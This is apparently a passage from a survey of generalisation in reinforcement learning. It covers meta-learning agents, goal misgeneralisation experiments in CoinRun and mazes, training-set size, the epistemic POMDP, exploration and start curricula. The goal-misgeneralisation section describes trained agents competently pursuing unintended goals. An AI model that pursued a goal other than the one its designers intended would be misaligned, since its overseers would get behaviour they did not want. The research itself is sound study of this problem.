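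The agents sometimes forgot where the target was and searched for it again. The figures come from the best of several training runs, and the results varied greatly between runs. Even so, these agents did better than Dhiman and colleagues' recurrent agents, which showed no sign of using what they had already seen of an unfamiliar maze. The mazes and training methods differed, so the comparison doesn't show why these agents did better.

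RL² leaves the network to learn what to remember. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) trains it to represent its uncertainty about the task explicitly. A recurrent encoder turns the agent's experience so far into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers that describes the current task. During training, a second network predicts past and future states and rewards from this description, so the description has to include information about cells the agent hasn't visited yet. The policy receives the current state and the distribution, so it can act differently when uncertainty is high. Without the prediction network and its training objective, the method reduces to RL².

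Their first experiment is almost the same as version (c). The agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a 5×5 grid, and the hidden goal can be anywhere except near the start. Every 15 steps the agent returns to the corner, while the goal stays in place. The agent loses 0.1 for each step off the goal and earns 1 for each step on it. As the agent searched, its predicted chance of a reward fell to zero in the cells it had visited, and its uncertainty almost vanished once it found the goal.

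Zintgraf and colleagues compared the agent with the best possible search strategy, which can be worked out for a grid this small. From the second episode onwards, the ideal searcher performed as well as an agent that already knew the goal, and VariBAD did so from the third. An agent using a common shortcut, in which it guesses one possible goal, walks straight to it and then guesses again, needed six episodes because it kept revisiting cells.

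In tests where simulated walking robots had to work out their goal, such as which direction to run in, only VariBAD and RL² adapted within a single episode. RL² learned more slowly and less stably than VariBAD, and scored lower on one of the tasks.

These methods suit tasks in which the goal stays the same long enough for the agent to benefit from searching for it, as when a robot works in one building for a day. They still need varied training, because the agent learns what to look for from the goals it trained on. If later tasks come from a different distribution, Zintgraf and colleagues expect the agent to draw the wrong conclusions from its experience and to act poorly under kinds of uncertainty it never encountered in training.

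## Rewards that fit more than one goal

An agent can observe everything it needs and still learn the wrong goal, because the training reward may fit several goals. In a grid where a green square always marks the top-right corner, a reward for reaching the square and a reward for reaching the corner have the same value at every step of training.

### Why training can't separate the two

As before, let R be the intended reward and R̃ a rival, and suppose they agree on every step that can occur in the training instances. A return is a sum of rewards, so for every policy π

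J_R(π, training contexts) = J_R̃(π, training contexts)

This holds for bad policies as well as good ones, so exploring the same instances more thoroughly doesn't help. The updates are also the same, because in the policy-gradient formula that Rajeswaran and colleagues use, rewards affect the update only through the advantage A, which is equal under R and R̃. Two agents trained with the same random seed, one on R and the other on R̃, would end up with the same weights.

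Once the square is no longer in the corner, the policy's behaviour depends partly on chance and partly on *inductive biases*, the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to find some solutions before others. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a choice between two settings of the network's weights that both perform well in training but behave differently elsewhere.

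Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the same policies best in every instance. The ambiguity is harmful when two rewards favour the same behaviour in training but different behaviour later. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an early version of *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes these two cases. The same distinction exists in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program tries to infer a goal from someone's behaviour.

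The problem can arise even when the two rewards sometimes disagree. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider training in which a share α of the instances can distinguish the goals and returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 1 in each distinguishing instance and nothing in the others, so its average return is at most α below the best possible. If training stops once the average return is within ε of the best, and α ≤ ε, it can stop at this policy. With one distinguishing instance in a hundred, pursuing the wrong goal perfectly lowers the average return by at most 0.01.

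The theorem shows only that training may accept such a policy, but in the paper's experiments training often found one. In two environments, agents trained on randomly drawn mazes pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the mazes distinguished it from the intended goal. In a third environment, the threshold was about 1%. Choosing training mazes by regret, the shortfall from the best possible return, usually lowered the share needed.

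### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, starts the agent at the left of a level full of enemies and obstacles. The only reward is for reaching a coin at the far right. Koch and colleagues trained an agent with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, then tested it on new levels with the coin in random but accessible places. The agent still avoided obstacles and ran to the end of the level. It sometimes hit the coin on the way but often missed it and carried on.

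They also trained agents with the coin placed at random 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of the time. The more often it moved in training, the less often the agents ran past it in the test. At 2%, they ran past it about a third as often as at 0%, although they died or got stuck more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say 2% is enough to prevent the failure in CoinRun, which somewhat overstates the result. Their own results suggest that designers shouldn't treat 2% as a general rule.

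A success rate can be misleading here because an agent that runs right will collect many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and compared the trained agent with a script that chose randomly among three rightward moves. They tested on 50,000 levels and used a different baseline from the original study.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
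|---|---|
| Script that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Trained with the coin always at the end | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both candidate goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose between them | 71.70% |

The trained agent beat the script by less than four points, which may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

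ACE is a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI, where some of the researchers work. It compared the training data with images from the new levels, which came without rewards, and produced two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. A person then looked at an example image for each and picked the coin. That one choice supplied information the training reward lacked, but it doesn't account for the whole improvement, because the ACE agent also practised on levels with moved coins, using its own estimate of the reward.

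Even "the end of the level" was ambiguous. Koch and colleagues examined the critic, the network that predicts returns, on 950 images. Its predictions were much higher near the end wall, and the coin made no discernible difference. When they made the wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the policy went straight through it in all 114 cases where the agent reached it. The critic had apparently learned to associate the wall with reward, while the policy had learned to move right. Reaching the wall and moving right both fitted the training levels as well as reaching the coin did.

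Koch and colleagues suggest that an agent is more likely to learn an unintended goal if that goal is simpler than the intended one, easier to predict, or provides more frequent feedback. Their Keys and Chests maze illustrates the effect of frequent feedback. The agent needs a key to open each chest, and only opening chests earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need. It sometimes even tried to reach the keys displayed in its inventory.

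### Wrong goals and plain incompetence

A low test return doesn't show whether an agent pursued the wrong goal or just acted incompetently. Shah and colleagues demonstrate the difference with an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. In training, a partner visited them in the right order and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck. When they gave it a partner that used a wrong order, it skilfully followed that partner from one penalty to the next, although it could observe the penalties, and scored worse than if it had stood still.

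They use the term *goal misgeneralisation* only for the second case. By their definition, the agent must still be capable of the intended task in the new situation, but its behaviour must fit some other goal and not the intended one. "Capable" means that a little more training would be enough for it to do the task well. The definition is about behaviour and doesn't require the network to represent a goal.

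Koch and colleagues tried to measure the distinction. They compared how probable an agent's moves would be if it were heading for some cell in a grid with how probable they would be if it were following a fixed table of reactions to what was in front of it. From this they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent going to the goal's old position was goal-directed, the same as for an agent that found the real goal. For an agent that wandered at random until it met a memorised route, the probability was 0.07. These were scripted paths in a 20×20 grid. In larger environments the calculation quickly becomes impractical, and it is hard to decide which goals to include.

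Under this definition, the failure requires some variety in training, because an agent that has only memorised a list of moves isn't competent enough to pursue a wrong goal. If the designer then randomises the start but not the goal, the agent can become competent but learn the wrong goal.

Short training episodes can create the same problem. In Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld, an agent gains reward for collecting apples, loses reward when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields for protection. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them, so shields were almost always useful. In 200-step tests, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this, because the agents then experienced a world without monsters during training.

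### A thousand agents and a yellow line

Koch and colleagues also tested whether agents go by colour or shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) describes the experiment. An agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went to the gem, apparently because it relied more on colour than on shape.

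Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a flaw in the test. The software shrank each image before passing it to the agent, which made the line disappear about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time. They built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible, trained over 1,000 agents, and evaluated them on more than 10 million episodes.

Their first 100 agents differed only in random seed, which set the network's initial weights and the training mazes. Most of them strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original study. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line while others still chose the gem. Nearly all remained good at navigating, so two runs of the same training program could produce equally capable agents that headed for different objects.

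The explanation seems to be how computers store colour. An image has separate red, green and blue channels, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. In training, an agent can find a yellow line equally well using the red or the green channel. An agent that relies on the red channel can see a yellow gem but may miss a green line, while one that relies on the green channel can see both, so it can't rule out the line by colour.

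To test this, the researchers trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds and made them choose between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly. Their choice predicted whether they would prefer a yellow gem to a red line, accounting for 56% of the variation between agents (R² = 0.56). The channel therefore explains much of the agents' behaviour, but neither following one channel nor preferring colour to shape explains all of it. One agent preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, which suggests that it had learned something about shape as well.

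Another result remains unexplained. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected no ambiguity when they trained agents to find a red line on black, because the line was visible only in the red channel. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, these agents again split about evenly. Both objects are visible in the red channel, so agents that had learned the line's shape should have chosen the yellow line.

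Rare exceptions also make testing harder. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, just one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A designer who tests one trained agent and then retrains it with a new seed can't assume the test results apply to the new agent.

### Goals left over from earlier training

If several goals fit the current reward, an agent's earlier training may influence which one it pursues. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find coloured shapes in randomly generated 8×8 mazes. Some agents learned one goal, such as a red cross, and others learned two in succession. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. The basic comparison used 108 agents, and another 190 trained in mazes containing a second object that earned no reward.

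The researchers then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one the agent reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including colours and shapes that had never appeared as goals, and ran 100 episodes per pair. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. For each agent, the researchers fitted a single score per object to three quarters of the pairs, and these scores predicted the agent's favourite in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

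Shape generally mattered more than colour, whereas the yellow-gem experiment is usually read as showing the opposite. Crosses had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest, probably because the maze walls were also black. But the relative influence of shape and colour depended on the goal. An agent trained on a red cross mainly went for crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly went for red things. The studies used different networks and images, and neither supports a general rule about colour and shape.

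Agents continued to favour features of their first goal after training on a second. If the goals shared a feature, the agents' preference for it grew stronger, and the second goal's new feature had less influence than it would have had otherwise.

Brown and Young explain these effects with a small model called *latent policy gradients*. In its simplest form, each colour and shape has a weight, and an object's value is the sum of its two weights. Training on a goal raises its value v to a fixed target V, and the two features share the increase equally:

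increase in each weight = (V − v) / 2

With V = 1 and all weights starting at 0, the model gives the following results.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the agent already assigns a positive value to red when it starts training on the red cross, so it has less to learn about crosses. It still values the red diamond at 1.25 and the red cross at 1. This simplified agent would reliably reach the red cross in training, but would choose the red diamond, its old goal, if both were present.

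The full model lets features differ in strength and affect one another. It has 57 parameters, shared by all 298 agents, and predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of goals alone. Its predictions were correct for 87.71% of the pairs that weren't near-ties. Accuracy fell to 77.28% when the model used only the last training stage, but only to 87.10% when it used every stage and ignored their order, so the list of past goals matters much more than their order. On a stricter score, which counts only which of the two objects the agent reached, the full model's accuracy was 79.03%.

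Those percentages come from the data used to fit the model, but the model did almost as well on training sequences left out of the fit. Parameters fitted only to one-stage agents also predicted two-stage agents much better than chance.

Retraining an agent on a new goal may not remove the old one. If the two goals share a feature, the agent may also learn little about the new goal's other features. The model could help a designer decide which combinations to test first. It can't replace the tests, because fitting it requires many agents trained in the same environment, and Brown and Young studied only mazes, one type of network and one training algorithm. They also trained each agent with a single seed, so their results don't show how much the preferences would vary across repeated runs.

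### Spurious features under another name?

Machine-learning researchers have long known that models rely on *spurious features*, which predict the right answer in training without being the reason for it. One image classifier confused wolves with huskies depending on whether there was snow in the background. A sceptic could say that a CoinRun agent that follows the wall instead of the coin is making the same mistake, and that describing the agent as having "goals" adds nothing.

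The sceptic is largely right about the cause. In both cases, several rules fit the training data and the model learns one of them. Koch and colleagues themselves connect their results to underspecification in D'Amour and colleagues' sense, and Shah and colleagues' definition isn't limited to reinforcement learning. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) shows that language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning can also rely on ordinary spurious features. In that study, factual questions that called for a web search came with a particular pair of answer tags, while mathematics questions required a Python interpreter. When the researchers added the tags to a mathematics question, the agent searched the web, which can be explained without attributing a goal to it.

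A reinforcement learning policy has both abilities and a goal it uses them for, and one can generalise when the other doesn't. An agent with the wrong goal can still find its way through a new maze, avoid new dangers and take many well-chosen steps towards a place its designer doesn't want it to reach, whereas a classifier that relies on snow in the background only gives a wrong label. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe this distinction as one between shortcut reward functions and shortcut policies, such as the habits that Suau and colleagues studied.

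How well this reply works depends on the example. CoinRun is well known but less convincing than the mazes, since "keep moving right and avoid obstacles" describes the agent about as well as any goal does, and a script without goals collected nearly as many coins. Koch and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. Each new maze required a different route, so moving in a fixed direction could not explain how it got there.

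Before trying to make an agent more capable, a designer has a reason to find out whether it failed through incompetence or by pursuing the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that evaluates those results. Better predictions would usually reduce incompetent behaviour in new situations, but if the evaluation is wrong, they would make the policy more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. The argument applies only by analogy to the maze and CoinRun agents, which don't plan with separate parts like these.

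## Too few training instances

Varying a task prevents memorisation only if the agent trains on enough variants. Suppose an agent trains on version (d) of the grid with only ten of the 600 start–goal pairs, each with a different goal. It sees its own cell and the goal's, so it has all the information it needs. But a start and a goal are 3⅓ moves apart on average, so the shortest routes for the ten pairs involve only about 33 of the 600 combinations of agent cell and goal cell. An agent that memorises a move for each of those gets a perfect training score, and training doesn't determine what it does in the other 567 or so.

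A neural network may do better than this, because it tends to treat similar inputs similarly. Only experiments can show how many instances it needs.

### Levels needed in CoinRun and RandomMazes

CoinRun, the game in the moved-coin experiment, was originally built to measure this. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) trained agents with PPO on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, or on an unlimited supply. Every agent trained for 256 million steps and then played new levels from the same generator. The researchers compared a small image-processing network with a deeper one. The table shows the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five runs.

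| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, test | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

When trained on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly all of those levels but only two thirds of new ones. With 4,000 training levels, the deeper network did almost as well on new levels as on the training levels, while the small one still did 12 points worse. The number of training instances an agent needs therefore depends on its network as well as on the task.

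Agents needed far more training instances to generalise to new mazes. In RandomMazes, the agent has a memory and sees a 9×9 patch of a maze up to 25 cells wide. After training on 1,000 mazes, it solved 92.1% of them and 68.1% of new ones. With 16,000, it solved 99.2% and 87.5%. Cobbe and colleagues still found a sizeable gap between training and test performance at 20,000 mazes, but it had disappeared by 128,000. The performance of Dhiman and colleagues' agents had levelled off at about 100 training mazes, but those agents had apparently learned only a general way of exploring.

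Using fewer levels doesn't always make training easier. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins, agents trained on 1,600 levels averaged 10.4 points on those levels, while agents trained on an unlimited supply averaged 16.0. Cobbe and colleagues think the easier levels in a large set teach skills that the harder ones require.

"Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning" also tests ways to improve generalisation when an agent trains on only 500 CoinRun levels. Several standard methods from supervised learning helped, such as masking random parts of the image. Making the agent's actions more random during training helped more than any of those, even though random actions usually make an agent play worse.

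### When the agent can see the answer but can't read it

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives one explanation, using the example of a robot that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. The robot can follow a hand-drawn map that marks the right enclosure, or look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time. It can learn to read every map from the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it then misreads more than 5% of new maps, looking through the windows would have worked better.

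The map always shows where the otters are, so the task is fully observable. But a robot trained on only a few maps can't read all the others, so the otters' location is partly hidden from it.

To make this precise, let D be the evidence from the training instances. Many different decision processes M are consistent with D, because they agree on the training instances and differ elsewhere. Someone who begins with a prior probability P(M) for each can update it to a posterior, P(M|D). The *epistemic POMDP* is a decision process built from this posterior:

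1. At the start of each episode, draw a process M from P(M|D).
2. Draw a start state from M, and use M's transitions and rewards until the episode ends.
3. Show the agent the current state s, but never which M is in force.

The full state is the pair (M, s), but the agent observes only s. Each M is a contextual MDP with all its instances.

Ghosh and colleagues' Proposition 5.1 assumes that the true process was itself drawn from the prior. For every policy π, it then holds that

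J_epistemic(π) = E[J_M(π) | D]

The left side is the policy's expected return in the epistemic POMDP, and the right side is its expected return in the test, given the training evidence. The proof is short because both sides average J_M(π) over the same posterior. The best policy for the epistemic POMDP is therefore also the best one for generalising from D. The assumption about the prior is strong, since nobody knows the right prior over, say, all possible video-game levels. The proposition therefore defines a target but doesn't provide a way to compute it.

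The earlier results about hidden goals therefore apply here too. The best policy will often need memory, and the best memoryless policy may have to choose some actions at random, even though a fully observable task always has an optimal policy that needs neither memory nor randomness.

### A guessing game

Ghosh and colleagues demonstrate this with a game based on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures. The agent sees a picture and guesses which of ten labels it has. A correct guess gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode. A wrong guess gives a reward of -1, and the agent guesses again at the same picture, up to 20 times.

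In one experiment, a DQN agent learned to label 10,000 pictures. The best policy in training is to label each picture correctly on the first guess, so the agent doesn't learn what to do after a wrong one. On a new picture, it either gets the label right at once or repeats the same wrong answer until time runs out.

A simplified example shows how much this hurts performance. Suppose there are only three possible labels, and the training evidence gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for a new picture. All three policies below guess the most likely label first.

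| After a wrong first guess | Calculation | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat it | 0.3 × (−20) | −6.0 |
| Guess at random among all three labels | 0.3 × (−3) | −0.9 |
| Eliminate it and try the next likeliest | 0.2 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−2) | −0.4 |

In the real game, the DQN agent likewise did worse on new pictures than a variant that guessed at random and one that eliminated failed guesses, although all three had the same training score. More training on the same pictures can't favour eliminating failed guesses, because the policies differ only after a wrong guess, and the agents no longer guess wrong in training.

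A policy with no memory of its past guesses should choose each label with a probability proportional to the square root of that label's probability. In the example, it would guess the most likely label about 52% of the time and score about −1.6, much better than −6. This may partly explain why random actions helped in CoinRun.

Randomness has to come at the right steps, though. Suppose an agent makes ten left-or-right choices in a row, the exit is at either the far left or the far right, and the agent returns to the start after a failed attempt. A good memoryless policy chooses at random once and then keeps going the same way, which it can do because its position shows which way it went first. Half its attempts succeed. If it also has a 10% chance of turning the wrong way at each of the nine later choices, about 19% succeed. If it chooses at random every time, about one in a thousand does.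 A general bonus for random behaviour rewards randomness at every choice, regardless of what the agent is unsure about.

### LEEP, an ensemble that randomises when it disagrees

Ghosh and colleagues turned the theory into an algorithm called LEEP (linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP). It approximates the possible worlds with different samples of the training levels.

1. Draw four samples from the training levels, with replacement, so that the samples overlap but differ.
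2. Train a separate policy on each sample with PPO, and penalise each policy for departing from the combined policy defined in the next step.
3. Combine the policies by taking the highest probability that any of them gives to each action, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π(a|s) = maxᵢ πᵢ(a|s) / Σ_b maxᵢ πᵢ(b|s)

If one policy goes left with probability 0.9 and another goes right with probability 0.9, the combined policy goes each way half the time. If all the policies go left with probability 0.9, so does the combined policy. The combined policy therefore acts more randomly in situations where the training levels don't determine what to do. It has no memory, so it can't rule out an action that has just failed.

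With 200 training levels per game, LEEP scored clearly higher than PPO on new levels of the Procgen games Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same on BigFish. Earlier work had found large generalisation gaps in all four games. With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO's test score fell during training until it was worse than that of the untrained, random policy, a decline that LEEP avoided.

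An ensemble without the penalty also beat PPO but didn't match LEEP, and averaging the four policies worked less well than taking the maximum. These comparisons suggest that the penalty and the maximum both contribute to LEEP's performance. They are weaker evidence for the theory behind LEEP because, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge, four samples are a very crude approximation of the agent's uncertainty.

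### Reachable and unreachable test instances

A designer who can't get more instances can make the agent visit more of the states in the ones available. How this helps depends on whether the test instances are reachable. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) defines a state as *reachable* if some sequence of actions from a training start has a non-zero chance of leading to it. A test instance is reachable if its start state is.

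In the ten-pair grid, the agent can walk to any cell but can't change the goal. It can therefore reach all 24 starts for each of the ten training goals, or 240 of the 600 pairs. It can't reach the other 360 because their goals never occur in training.

An agent can prepare for reachable test instances by exploring. No action leads out of the set of reachable states, so a policy that acts optimally in all of them is also optimal in every reachable test. Even a memorised table of actions would be enough, and Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) concede in *Explore-Go* that "generalisation" may not be the best word for this.

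That argument gives no guarantee for unreachable instances, but exploration helped there too. In the 2023 study, researchers trained DQN agents on 40 instances of Four Rooms and kept all their experience in the replay buffer. Agents that explored for longer did better both on new starts in familiar layouts and on layouts with new doorways, although their training scores barely changed. When the researchers froze the networks' early layers and retrained the rest on a narrow set of successful routes, the advantage remained. Exploration had apparently improved the features that the early layers extract from the image.

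*Explore-Go* offers a reason, using a small cross-shaped world. The agent starts at the end of one arm and has to reach the centre. Each of the four training instances has its own starting arm and background colour, so an agent that takes the shortest route can choose its move from the colour alone. The agent can also move directly between the ends of neighbouring arms. If it does this before heading for the centre, it sees every colour with every arm, and the colour no longer predicts the right move. PPO agents learned the four training instances almost perfectly but often failed on a new colour. Varying their starting positions during training significantly improved their performance on the new colour.

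Exploration can break only the links that the agent's moves can change. In version (b), the green square stays in its corner wherever the agent goes.

Explore-Go, which lets the agent wander before each episode, made no significant difference to test scores in 11 of the 16 Procgen games, seemed to help in three, and may have done slight harm in two. The researchers suspect that their exploring agent was poor at finding new states. In the three games where the method seemed to help, other objects move by themselves, so even an agent that hardly moves encounters varied states.

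The method worked better in the follow-up study, *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*. Weltevrede and colleagues trained DQN and PPO agents on 200 instances of Four Rooms and tested them on 200 unreachable ones, and the method improved the results of both. It also helped in a first-person labyrinth. The wandering counted towards the total steps, so these agents did better despite learning from less data. Most of the tasks involved reaching a place or a position, so the benefit may not extend to other kinds of task.

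### Trial and error compared with imitation

If experience away from the best route helps, an agent that learns by trial and error should have an advantage over one that only copies perfect demonstrations. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (Song, 2025) compared the two in Habitat, a simulator of real buildings. One agent learned with PPO and the other by imitating the shortest routes. Both used the same kind of recurrent network and trained on 2,000 start–goal pairs in each of four buildings.

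On training pairs, the imitator succeeded about 96% of the time and beat PPO by 13% on SPL, the path-efficiency score. On new pairs in the same buildings, PPO did better on both measures and succeeded 96.75% of the time. PPO also did better in 14 new buildings.

Song then gave the imitator demonstrations for another 2,000 pairs in each building. This almost closed the gap in SPL, but the imitator still reached the goal much less often than PPO. When it did reach the goal, it took the shortest route, while PPO also reached it by longer routes.

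Song suggests that PPO combines pieces of past journeys, including failed ones, into new routes. The experiment didn't test this directly, and a simpler explanation also fits. The demonstrations never leave the shortest route, so an imitator that makes a wrong turn ends up somewhere it has no data about, while PPO trains on the consequences of its own wrong turns. Unlike the imitator, PPO also received a reward at every step for getting closer to the goal, calculated from a map of the building. Without that reward, it failed completely.

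Training in four buildings instead of one improved both agents in new buildings but made them worse on new pairs in familiar buildings. The number of training pairs per building was the same, so the decline wasn't caused by having fewer examples from each building. Song suspects that similar journeys need different routes in different buildings, and that a larger network and more data might reduce this conflict.

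### From small instances to larger ones

An agent can sometimes train on a few small instances and solve much larger ones. In *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods*, Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2023) did this with planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or carrying balls between rooms. The table shows results for the better of their two training algorithms. At each step, the policy moved to the state it rated highest among those it hadn't visited.

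| Puzzle | Size in training | Size in the test | Test instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks into a tower | 4–7 blocks | 8–17 blocks | 100% |
| Carrying balls | 1–9 balls | 12–50 balls | 100% |
| Operating a lift | 2–8 floors | Up to 59 floors | 100% |
| Collecting rewards in a grid with obstacles | 3–10 cells wide | 15–25 cells wide | 80% |
| Collecting spanners to tighten nuts | Up to 4 nuts | Up to 12 nuts | 68% |

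This works because the designer supplies a lot of structure. The policy receives a list of facts, such as which block is on which, and the facts that must be true at the end. A graph neural network processes these facts and applies the same weights to every object, so it can handle any number of them. The policy must also be given the states it could move to next, because it chooses among those states rather than among named actions, which change with the objects.

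Training also covered the small instances thoroughly. The algorithm sampled states at random from throughout each instance and trained on single moves. Following the policy for several moves at a time gave worse results, much as a narrow range of start states did in the walking tasks.

The method also needs a network that can represent the relevant facts and an objective that a compact rule can meet. In the reward-collecting grids, the policy sometimes couldn't find its way to the nearest reward because its 30-layer network can't measure distances of more than 30 steps. In a delivery puzzle, where the policy solved only 36% of the test instances, the network couldn't represent whether a vehicle was in the city where its package had to go. Ståhlberg and colleagues added that fact to the input. They also rewarded the policy for reaching the goal without going in circles, instead of training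 it to find the shortest plan, which no compact rule finds in every instance. With both changes, the policy solved every test instance.

Mustakim and Lehnert (2026) study the question theoretically in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. Their example is a version of the children's game "hot and cold" on an infinite grid. The agent doesn't see its position and learns only whether its last move took it closer to the goal. In training it starts within three steps of the goal, but in the test it may start much further away. There are infinitely many possible positions, but the agent can find the goal efficiently by keeping track of which of eight directions to move in.

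The theory assumes that the agent sorts its possible histories into a limited number of groups, called *abstract states*, and acts the same way throughout each group. Mustakim and Lehnert prove that the agent's loss in the test, compared with the best possible policy, is at most

1/(1 − γ) × Σ (approximation error + estimation error)

where the sum covers the situations that the best policy visits in the test and those that the agent's own policy visits. The approximation error comes from grouping histories that really differ in their rewards or in what happens next. The estimation error comes from differences between the training and test tasks after the grouping.

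Too few groups increase the first error, because the agent may have to act the same way in situations that need different actions. The second error grows when there are too many, because the test will include groups the agent never learned about in training. In the hot-and-cold game, agents that used only their last one or two moves and signals made many more mistakes than those that used the last four. But each extra step multiplies the number of possible groups by up to eight, so a longer memory requires more training.

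Mustakim and Lehnert conclude that an agent needs a small, finite set of abstract states to generalise to larger tasks. However, their upper bound on the loss only shows when an agent is guaranteed to do well, which doesn't imply that other agents must fail. In their experiment, they also chose how to group histories into abstract states and worked out the policy from the agent's true positions. An agent that learns by trial and error would have to discover the grouping for itself.

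## Choosing the range of situations to train on

Designers could avoid over-specifying a task by training the agent on every situation it might meet, but they often narrow the task because agents learn narrow tasks faster and may never make progress on wide ones. In *Position*, Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024) call such adjustments *environment shaping* and regard the manual work they require as the main obstacle to using reinforcement learning on new robots.

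With three simulated robots, they removed one of the designers' choices at a time and retrained the policy. They scored every policy in an unshaped environment, which they define as keeping the robot and its surroundings in one standard arrangement.

| Robot | All design choices kept | Single start | Single goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegro (a hand holding an object) | 38,777 | 0 | 141,155 |
| Humanoid | 7,554 | 5,735 | – |
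| Anymal (four legs) | −45 | −17 | −2,516 |

With a single goal, the hand's score almost quadrupled, while Anymal's fell sharply. With a single start, the hand learned nothing useful, even though the test presumably used that same start. Narrowing a task can therefore make it easier or impossible to learn, depending on the robot.

Training on a wider range of situations can also help a policy learn a hard task. Park and colleagues describe training a four-legged robot to run fast. Giving it only high-speed commands can hinder learning, so designers use a wider range of speeds than they need and begin with the slow ones.

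### Random starts and goals

The simplest way to widen a task is to draw the start and the goal at random. This is easy in the 5×5 grid, where every cell is a valid position. For a robot, many random arrangements are physically impossible. Park and colleagues note that if a designer randomly shifts the dishes in a loaded dishwasher, most of the resulting arrangements have dishes passing through each other, and discarding these may leave almost none. Engineers work around this with task-specific tricks, such as dropping objects into a bin in random order and letting the simulated physics settle them.

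Valid starting states may still be too hard to learn from. In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to put a ring on a peg and to turn a key in a lock, rewarding it only for success. When trained from uniformly random starts, the arm learned to succeed about 10% of the time with the ring and 2% with the key, and only when it began very close to the goal.

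Sampling start positions uniformly also caused a problem in a simple maze. If the few early successes all started on one side of the goal, the policy learned to move in the direction that led from that side to the goal, wherever it started.

### Starts that move outward from the goal

Florensa and colleagues' remedy was to train backwards from the goal:

1. Begin with one state in which the task is complete, such as the key turned in the lock.
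2. Take random actions from there for 50 steps at a time, and collect the states along the way as possible starts.
3. Train from 200 of these, plus 100 useful starts from earlier rounds so that the policy doesn't forget them.
4. Keep the starts from which the policy succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time.
5. Take random actions from those, and repeat.

Starting the agent near the goal helps because it often succeeds there by chance. If the goal is 50 cells from the closed end of a corridor, an agent that starts at the closed end and moves at random needs 2,500 steps on average to reach it. An agent that starts in the cell next to the goal reaches it on the first move half the time.

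The random actions in step 2 also avoid impossible starts, since they only produce states the robot can reach. With this method, the arm learned both tasks from a wide range of distant starts. It learned more slowly without the selection in step 4.

The method needs a simulator that can begin an episode in any state, and at least one known goal state. The task also has to be reversible, so that random actions can lead from the goal back to every start. This rules out tasks such as breaking an egg, but not pulling a key out of a lock. Because all the starts lead to one goal, the resulting task resembles version (b) of the grid and is still over-specified if the goal will move.

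### Domain randomisation and procedural generation

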